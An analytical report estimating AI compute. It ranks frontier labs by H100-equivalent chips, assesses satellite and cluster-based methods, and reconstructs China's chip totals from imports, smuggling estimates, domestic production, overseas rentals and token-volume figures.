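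The 57% rests partly on Alphabet's accounts, which list $16.8 billion in 2025 for a category that is mostly shared AI research. Google's own chips probably cost it less than $1 per H100e-hour, so half of that sum would pay for about a million H100e all year. But Alphabet doesn't say how much went to compute, and the category also includes salaries and some legal costs. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If the cloud business used half of Google's compute, only 10% would be left for search, advertising and the consumer version of Gemini.

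The estimate for DeepMind is 1.58 million H100e, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Epoch AI considers any DeepMind share from about 32% to 67% of the 3.4 million running chips plausible. DeepMind's total could therefore range, from uncertainty about the share alone, from 1.1 million, below the estimate for Anthropic, to 2.3 million, well above the estimate for OpenAI.

Meta poses the same problem, because it uses much of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Meta had 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI assigns about half of that to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch calls its range for that share "vibe-sy", because the evidence includes offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast. Adding about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity brings the lab's total to roughly a million.

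### Ranking the five laboratories

Epoch AI knows most about SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which used two sites near Memphis called Colossus 1 and 2. Its parent, SpaceX, is a listed company and has published chip counts for both sites. They held at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for rented and other capacity. The main uncertainty is whether part of an extension to Colossus 2 was already running. Epoch AI's methodology gives a total of 635,000 H100e, while its launch announcement gave 615,000.

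| Laboratory | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a partly guessed share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a partly guessed share |
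| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements about two sites |

The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100e, less than 40% of the 16 million that were probably running worldwide.

The intervals support this order more strongly for some pairs of laboratories than for others. The next table gives the chance that the laboratory with the lower estimate actually had more compute, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

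| Pair | Ratio of estimates | Chance that the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.1 | About 40% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.5 | About 8% |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 1.3 | About 20% |
| Anthropic and Meta | 1.2 | About 30% |
| Meta and SpaceXAI | 1.6 | About 8% |

Errors in two companies' estimates are not always independent. Epoch AI warns that the companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is hardly in doubt, because both estimates depend on the same uncertain total. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic may also share an error, because both power figures come from OpenAI. If both figures include cooling, both estimates are too high, but the ratio between them barely changes. OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025, and Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had less compute.

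The data therefore support ranking OpenAI above Anthropic, with SpaceXAI probably last, but they can't establish whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind led. The size of a lead is less certain than its direction. If the errors are independent, OpenAI's 1.5-fold lead over Anthropic has a 90% range of about 0.9 to 2.3. If Anthropic's fleet also quadruples every year, that range corresponds to anything from roughly level to a seven-month lead for OpenAI.

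These totals include the experiments, failed runs and RL that laboratories do not report, but they don't show how a laboratory divides its chips between training, RL and serving. If OpenAI and Anthropic each used half of their chips for research, OpenAI also had about 1.5 times as much research compute as Anthropic. If OpenAI used half but Anthropic used two thirds, the share of its spending that went to research in the first half of 2026, OpenAI's lead was a factor of 1.1.

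H100e totals are also a poor guide to serving capacity because they leave out memory and networking. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that accounts for both, in which the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A laboratory with newer chips may therefore lead by more in serving capacity than in H100e.

Rentals between competitors have since changed these counts. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's fleet had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, and the rental left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. If the chips are Blackwells, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the long-term prices of August 2025. Estimating the number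 of chips from that payment at 2025 prices would give a count about three times too high.

### Cluster size as a proxy

Analysts also compare laboratories by their largest clusters, groups of chips connected closely enough to train one model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 such systems from 2019 to early 2025, using data mostly from company announcements and existing lists. It includes systems that were on a single campus and had at least 1% of the computing speed of the leading system at the time.

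Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, but coverage is very uneven. It includes 20% to 37% of all H100s but under 4% of Google's TPUs. By company, it includes about 43% of Meta's H100s and 5% of Google's. Nvidia's customers often publicise their clusters, while Google has little reason to announce chips that it doesn't sell. Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative, but an analyst who ranked companies by their known clusters could easily put Meta above Google, even though Google owned about twice as much compute.

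Satellite images and building permits are available whether or not a company wants publicity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how researchers recognise AI data centres by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then use that figure to estimate IT power. If they don't know which chips a site uses, they infer the type from the site's ownership and opening date.

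Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, from its seven cooling towers, which have two 5.5-metre fans each. The cooling water flow given in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Errors can be much larger if researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for one building. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

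Coverage has improved quickly. Epoch AI put it at 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide as of November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46% of deployed compute, with an interval of 30% to 79%. The uncovered share probably includes many sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention.

Even when a site is well measured, its user may be unknown. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100e, an eighth the size of DeepMind's whole fleet at the end of 2025, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

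A site's size sets an upper limit on the compute of any run confined to it. Colossus had 200,000 Hopper chips in March 2025, with a combined rated speed of 2 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day run could use at most 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The actual run may be far smaller, or the site may be serving customers instead. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its most advanced models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000, so an estimate based on the full cluster would have been three times too high.

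The limit also fails if a run uses several sites. Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 that way, and OpenAI GPT-4.5.

### Reinforcement learning across several sites

RL could make training across multiple sites much more common. In pretraining, the chips must constantly combine their updates to the model's parameters, so slow connections between sites leave them idle. In RL, the servers that generate rollouts can work separately. They need a new copy of the parameters from time to time, and the text they send back takes little bandwidth.

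The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and a training step lasted about 1,000 seconds. Sending the whole model to another site after every step would therefore take about half a gigabit per second. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8-bit precision would need 8 gigabits per second if its steps took as long. A fibre link between data centres can carry either amount.

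If a laboratory divided its chips between generation and learning in the same 20-to-8 ratio as Ettinger and colleagues, and generated all rollouts away from the site where the model learned, that site would hold only two sevenths of the run's chips. An outsider who assumed the run could use no more chips than that site held would underestimate the total by a factor of 3.5. The remaining chips could be at sites below 100 MW, where satellite coverage is weakest.

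This arithmetic shows that scattered RL is technically feasible, but leading laboratories may not use it. The reports about Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 are evidence that Google DeepMind and OpenAI can coordinate distant sites. However, those models predate RL taking a large share of training, and the reports don't show where either company now generates its rollouts. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push developers towards several sites in any case, and suggest that analysts may then have to measure a company's total compute instead of its largest machine.

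## Chip counts for China and the United States

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from just over 5% to about 14%, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's count of chips that companies own gives Chinese firms just over 5% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk puts China's access at 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the same 20 million, because it includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users rent abroad.

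The American lead varies just as much. The five largest American owners hold 71% of the world total, about 13 times China's share. By location, the United States has 72% and China has 10%, a lead of about 7 to 1. American use is harder to estimate. If American users had every chip that ChinaTalk doesn't assign to China, they would lead by 6 to 1, or by between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1 across ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for China's use. The true ratios must be somewhat lower, since users in other countries have some of the remaining chips.

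### Rebuilding ChinaTalk's total

ChinaTalk adds up four sources of chips:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's chip count, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022. For another year they could buy the H800 and the A800, which is based on the A100. After the United States tightened the controls, they bought about 1.5 million of the slower H20, until it was restricted in April 2025. H20s make up almost half of the legal imports, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

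Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of domestic chips. Nine smaller companies, led by Alibaba's chip business T-Head, made the rest.

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total, close to the customs-based share. Epoch AI's ownership data give a similar total. Just over 5% of 20 million H100e is about 1.1 million, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000, gives nearly 1.8 million.

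The agreement between these two sums is weak evidence that either is right, because ChinaTalk took most of its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. The customs-based share is a better check because it starts from different records. But it may cover part of 2026, and customs records can miss smuggled chips, so part of the match could be coincidence.

ChinaTalk's overall range is probably too wide. The four lower limits add up to 1.75 million and the four upper limits to 4.8 million, so the total would reach either end of the published range only if all four parts were at their lowest or all at their highest values. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is about 2.2 to 4 million.

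These totals are for the end of 2025, and China's share of owned chips has probably fallen since. In a report on Huawei's production, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100e, more than all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Adding only these two amounts to the ownership data would lower China's share to about 4.5%. Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 could raise it, but the American licences reportedly cap each customer at 75,000 chips.

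### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from indictments and press investigations that describe chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and from reporting inside China on the dealers who sell them.

The allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100e total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's records of the company's sites covered only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e.

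Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, although other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips went there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro chips, and allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips were smuggled.

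Epoch AI then assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the 90% range for this rate as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The same detected cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% rate as at 80%. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

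The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. It allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the H20 was banned and the Financial Times found that smugglers had sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips. It also adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, which it thinks are a minority. The median is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

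Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate, and gets 660,000 H100e with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower limit is above that of either estimate alone because a low draw from one is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, but both methods rely on journalists and prosecutors having noticed a representative sample of the trade.

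The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, built an earlier smuggling model based on dealers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling had likely been large enough to significantly undermine the controls. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. ChinaTalk used the median for its own 2024 estimate and counted every chip as one H100e. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s, so the total should be about 103,000 H100e.

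ChinaTalk's simulation initially gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025, which rose 30% to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro indictment broke. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is higher, at 480,000, mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. The two are much closer on the number of chips, with cumulative medians of 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Both models borrow from the earlier CNAS model, so the three are not independent.

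### Trade records from Malaysia

Trade statistics provide separate evidence because both the exporting and importing countries should record every legal shipment. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer may have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs even if the exporter lied to Malaysian customs.

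If the whole $3.2 billion gap consists of AI servers at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, it represents about 180,000 H100e. Smuggled chips often sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would reduce the figure to between 90,000 and 120,000. Adding these chips to Epoch AI's 660,000 could count some of them twice, since some of the shipments may belong to schemes already in its database. The gap could also have innocent causes, such as goods that passed through Malaysia without entering its export statistics.

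Imports into Malaysia are more ambiguous. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports, from Taiwanese government data, that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. The surge raised suspicion that traders were sending the chips on to China, but companies were also building large data centres in Malaysia that needed the same chips.

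The smuggling cases in which officials or researchers have identified specific shipments are much smaller. In June 2026, Malaysian customs stopped 72 AI servers that the exporter had declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China over three years. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents name. Still, the high estimates of smuggling are based mainly on two large cases and an assumed detection rate, and few traced shipments support them.

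### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and the hardest to check. Customs records show where a chip went but not who logs in to it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates upper and lower limits for the amount rented. For the upper limit, she starts from Epoch AI's 20 million H100e and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American frontier laboratories use at cloud providers leaves about 11 million, and sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers lowers the limit to about 9 million. Chinese firms would reach it only if they rented every chip on the market. Her lower limit, 670,000 H100e, is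 the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to that.

ChinaTalk assigns a range to each known cluster, adds the ranges together and scales up the total to allow for undiscovered clusters. The most important cluster is one that Oracle supplies to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and the estimate also covers data centres in America, Europe and other parts of Asia. The median estimate is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

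King's lower limit and ChinaTalk's median differ by a factor of only 1.5, and the multiplier for undiscovered clusters could explain much of the difference. Neither method can detect unreported rentals through shell companies or small cloud providers. Even King's lower figure would add about 60% to the compute that Chinese companies own through official channels.

A chip's category can also depend on where it is, even when its user is the same. Megaspeed's missing chips count as smuggled if they went to China, and as rented if they are in another Southeast Asian data centre serving Chinese customers. The difference affects the total for chips hosted in China but not the total for Chinese use.

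ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection seems weak, because a run confined to one Malaysian data centre exchanges almost all its data inside the building, and the operator only has to deliver the training data and collect the model. According to Fortune (2025), The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there on Nvidia chips and bring them home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

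The November 2026 US rule on remote access could shrink this part of the total, so an estimate for 2025 may not hold for 2027.

### How good the chips are

Because H100e leaves out memory bandwidth, it understates the H20's usefulness for serving models. The chip has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, so the 1.5 million H20s in China count as only 224,000 H100e.

If each H20 could serve as many users as an H100, China's H20s would count as 1.5 million H100s for that purpose, and ChinaTalk's total would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million. But China's share would not rise in proportion, because many newer chips elsewhere also have more memory bandwidth than the H100.

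Prices suggest that buyers valued the H20 far more than its arithmetic speed alone would justify. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $80,000 per H100e, while the servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100e at the manufacturer's prices. Chinese firms had few legal alternatives, which would have made them willing to pay more, but they probably would not have bought so many H20s if only arithmetic speed mattered.

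Huawei's ratings, by contrast, probably overstate how its chips perform in practice. The Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, is rated at 0.77 H100e. DeepSeek's research suggests that it reaches 60% of an H100's performance in inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would be worth 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. This would reduce ChinaTalk's full total by 4% and the domestic part by 12%.

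The 910C's memory bandwidth is close to the H100's, so memory doesn't explain the shortfall. Software probably explains more of it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them, and otherwise accept higher costs on Chinese ones.

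H100e can understate Huawei's hardware in other ways. It excludes networking, and Huawei connects 384 chips into one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has half the H100's 8-bit speed but similar memory bandwidth, so on paper H100e undervalues it for serving models. A correction could therefore raise or lower China's total, depending on the chip and its workload, and no single discount would suit all of China's chips.

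### The Horinger data centre

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100e in operation by August 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The Horinger campus draws about 170 megawatts of IT power and provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,210 at a site with Nvidia's GB200s. An analyst who knew only the power and assumed GB200s would estimate 206,000 H100e at Horinger, two and a half times the correct figure. The same mistake across the country would greatly overstate the compute from a large Chinese building programme.

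Buildings are also a poor guide to the number of working chips. One of the Horinger buildings was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch AI estimates that it began operating in May 2026. It inferred that date from signs such as parked cars and spinning cooling fans, which appear blurred in satellite images. It also assumes that only about 76% of the racks are occupied, based on a report about the wider district. Assuming full occupancy instead would overstate the compute by about a third.

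Horinger is still large enough for a major training run. If all its chips worked on one model for 100 days at 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok-3's training compute. Huawei's software might make 30% utilisation hard to reach. Huawei owns the chips, but the satellite images can't show whether it trains its own models on them or rents them to others.

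### China's official figure

Chinese officials publish national totals of their own. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, according to which the country's AI compute reached 1,590,000 petaFLOPS by the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second. The comment doesn't give the number format, and chips run much faster with shorter numbers, so the figure could mean very different things:

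| Assumed precision | Rated speed of one H100 (petaFLOPS) | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit | 0.067 | 24 million |

The 32-bit reading is impossible for AI chips alone because it exceeds the world total. It is still worth checking because Chinese plans use that format. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), for example, cites a national target for 2025 of 300,000 petaFLOPS at 32-bit precision.

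If the official total is measured at 16-bit precision, it is close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) supports the 16-bit reading by citing a Chinese industry conference's figure of 788,000 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision in June 2025. If the official total, which is the later figure, used 8-bit precision, China's compute would not have grown in the second half of the year.

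But 16-bit precision implies that it doubled in those six months, an increase of about 810,000 H100e. The research firm IDC had projected only 1,037,000 petaFLOPS for the end of the year. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in all of 2025, worth at most 620,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling that year is 312,000. To add that much, China would have had to install almost a full year's supply of Huawei and smuggled chips in half a year. Officials may have counted a wider range of chips in the later figure, or included chips that were not yet running. The 16-bit reading is still the most likely, but its closeness to ChinaTalk's total may be a coincidence.

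### Which firms use the chips, and for what

These national totals can't be used to rank Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers into one category, and ChinaTalk's domestic figures come from sellers' reports, which give the number of chips sold but seldom name the buyers. Developers' documents add little. In a survey of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform, Hugging Face found that Zhipu was the only notable laboratory to disclose in its training documentation that it used Huawei's Ascend chips. ByteDance's overseas clusters suggest that it has far more compute than most of its Chinese competitors, but there is no comparable evidence about how it divides its chips in China.

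ChinaTalk also counts every chip sold, including those that have since burned out. Smuggled chips may be out of service more often than others because Nvidia won't repair them, though Chinese engineers may be able to.

A chip's type is only weak evidence of how it is used. A fleet with 1.5 million H20s looks like one built for serving, but H20s also suit generating RL rollouts. If a Chinese laboratory moved 100,000 H20s between these two tasks, the counts in this section would not change.

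## Token volumes and token prices as evidence of serving compute

Chip counts don't show how much of a fleet serves users. To estimate that part, outsiders can start from the number of tokens a model processes, which some companies disclose, or from the price per token, which most companies publish. The calculation from volume is:

*chips needed = tokens per hour ÷ (tokens per chip-hour × fleet utilisation)*

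Throughput, or tokens per chip-hour, is the number of tokens a chip processes in an hour of use. Suppose a service processes a trillion tokens an hour. If each chip processes 10 million tokens per hour of use and half the chips are in use at any moment, the service needs 200,000 chips.

The throughput and utilisation terms in the denominator must not both account for idle time. Some throughput figures are averages over every hour in which chips were assigned to a service, including quiet hours. With those figures, dividing by utilisation as well would count idle time twice.

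### Why throughput varies

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models throughput for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. In the main example, it runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

The rack processes the whole prompt at once but writes the answer token by token, reading the parameters from memory for each token. At 4-bit precision the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and reading them takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A single read can serve every request in the batch, so serving more users at once adds little time.

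For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's formulas give about 109,000 output tokens per second with 100 simultaneous users and 667,000 with 870 users. Above 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and larger batches no longer increase throughput. The same hardware therefore produces far fewer tokens for a service with few users than for a busy one.

Longer prompts also reduce throughput, because the model stores intermediate results for all the text so far and rereads them for every token it writes. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens all the GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6. The last column below adds the input tokens that the chips would process at the same time.

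| Prompt and answer length | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

From the shortest prompts to the longest, output tokens fall by a factor of 40, but the total of input and output tokens falls by less than a factor of three. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a company counts only output tokens or input tokens as well.

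Caching further reduces the compute needed for input tokens. If many requests begin with the same text, or an AI agent keeps returning to the same documents, the provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them. The repeated tokens still count towards the volume but need almost no new arithmetic. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, raises throughput by a further factor of 1.6 to 2 in Epoch AI's model.

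Real systems fall short of these formulas. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs and found that the model fit best when it assumed chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. With those corrections, a GB200 rack generates about 400,000 tokens per second at the shortest prompt length. This equals 8 million output tokens per H100e-hour, or 72 million tokens when input is included.

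### DeepSeek's serving fleet

DeepSeek has disclosed how many chips it used for serving and how many tokens they processed, which is enough to calculate throughput directly. According to its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), the company served V3 and R1 on an average of 1,814 H800s, with a peak of 2,224, over 24 hours in late February 2025. In that time, the chips processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of which came from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

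| Tokens counted | Millions per H800-hour |
|---|---|
| All input and output | 17.8 |
| All except cached input | 10.0 |
| Output only | 3.9 |

An H800 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these are also figures per H100e-hour. They are averages over the hours in which DeepSeek had assigned the chips to serving, so they already include time chips spent waiting between requests. They exclude the hours that some chips spent on research and training at night.

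Epoch AI's model gives twice DeepSeek's output per H100e-hour, even with longer prompts relative to answers. It assumes newer hardware, 4-bit parameters and a constant full load. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute demand used 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour to convert business customers' usage into chips. If that figure covers both input and output, DeepSeek's is 22 times as high.

### Disclosed token volumes

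Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the company's volume at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces", or about 105 trillion a day. Epoch AI thinks this very likely includes both input and output tokens, and that AI summaries in Google Search account for much of it. Google also reports that developers and businesses processed 19 billion tokens a minute through its application programming interface (API) in May 2026. That rate had reached 32 billion a minute, or 46 trillion a day, by the company's third-quarter earnings call, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*.

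The only figure for OpenAI covers its API and leaves out ChatGPT. *The Compute Crunch*, by the newsletter writer saanyaojha, reports that API volume rose from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in roughly five months. The higher rate is about 22 trillion tokens a day.

ByteDance's cloud business said its Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, more than ten times as many as a year earlier (凤凰网科技, *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿*, 2026). China's National Data Administration counted 21.1 quadrillion tokens nationwide in 2025. The agency's daily count rose from 100 trillion at the end of that year to over 140 trillion by late March 2026 (People's Daily, *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025*, 2026).

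TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports a much higher figure, over 500 trillion tokens a day as of June, but doesn't name the body that measured it. A Tencent executive repeated the figure in October, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026). But an official report released in November still used the March figure of 140 trillion, according to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026).

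The two Chinese national figures probably don't count the same things. At the start of April, ByteDance reported 120 trillion tokens a day, according to HK01's *120萬億Token！中國AI正在「卷」死美國* (2026). That was 86% of the national figure for late March. By June, ByteDance's 180 trillion was 36% of the new national figure of 500 trillion. If both national figures had the same scope, all other Chinese providers together would have gone from 20 trillion to 320 trillion tokens a day in three months, while ByteDance, the market leader, grew by half. The June figure is also higher than the 440 trillion a day that the newsletter Exponential View estimated for the whole world a little earlier.

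China has no settled standard for counting tokens. In November 2026 the National Data Administration said it would improve the standards for measuring and billing them, according to NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push*. Token totals also mix very different kinds of work. According to HK01, a minute of generated video takes more than a million tokens, over a hundred times as many as an ordinary text conversation. A video token may also take much more or less compute than a text token.

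The next table converts the token volumes to chip counts at three throughputs, in tokens per H100e-hour: 0.8 million (ChinaTalk), 17.8 million (DeepSeek) and 72 million (Epoch AI's model with short prompts).

| Service | Trillion tokens a day | H100e at 0.8 million | H100e at 17.8 million | H100e at 72 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 105 | 5.5 million | 250,000 | 61,000 |
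| Google API | 46 | 2.4 million | 108,000 | 27,000 |
| OpenAI API | 22 | 1.1 million | 51,000 | 13,000 |
| ByteDance's Doubao | 180 | 9.4 million | 420,000 | 104,000 |
| China, March 2026 | 140 | 7.3 million | 330,000 | 81,000 |
| China, June 2026 | 500 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 290,000 |

For each service, the highest estimate is ninety times the lowest. The lowest throughput can't be right for Google's whole volume, because Google would have needed more chips than it owned at the end of 2025. For the Chinese volumes, the same throughput implies several times as many chips as anyone thinks China has. The highest throughput is a benchmark result for one model at full load, which a real service is unlikely to sustain all day.

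Token growth is not a good measure of compute growth either. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) cites industry ministry data showing that China's AI computing capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026. ByteDance's token volume grew more than tenfold over the same period. More efficient models, more caching and busier chips could all have contributed to the difference.

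### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute. The first counts chips and comes to either 2.7 or 2.8 million H100e, depending on the article. The second adds up the country's AI workloads and calculates how many chips they require. ChinaTalk describes the second as less precise and as a cross-check on the first.

ChinaTalk starts with serving, and estimates that Chinese workloads keep 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. The largest category is domestic business use through APIs, at about 50,000. Recommendation algorithms for shopping and video apps take 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial systems take 45,000, though ChinaTalk is least confident in that last figure. It then assumes that 55% of the chips deployed for serving are busy, since companies need spare capacity for peaks and demand drops overnight. Dividing 237,000 by 55% gives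 431,000 H100e deployed for serving.

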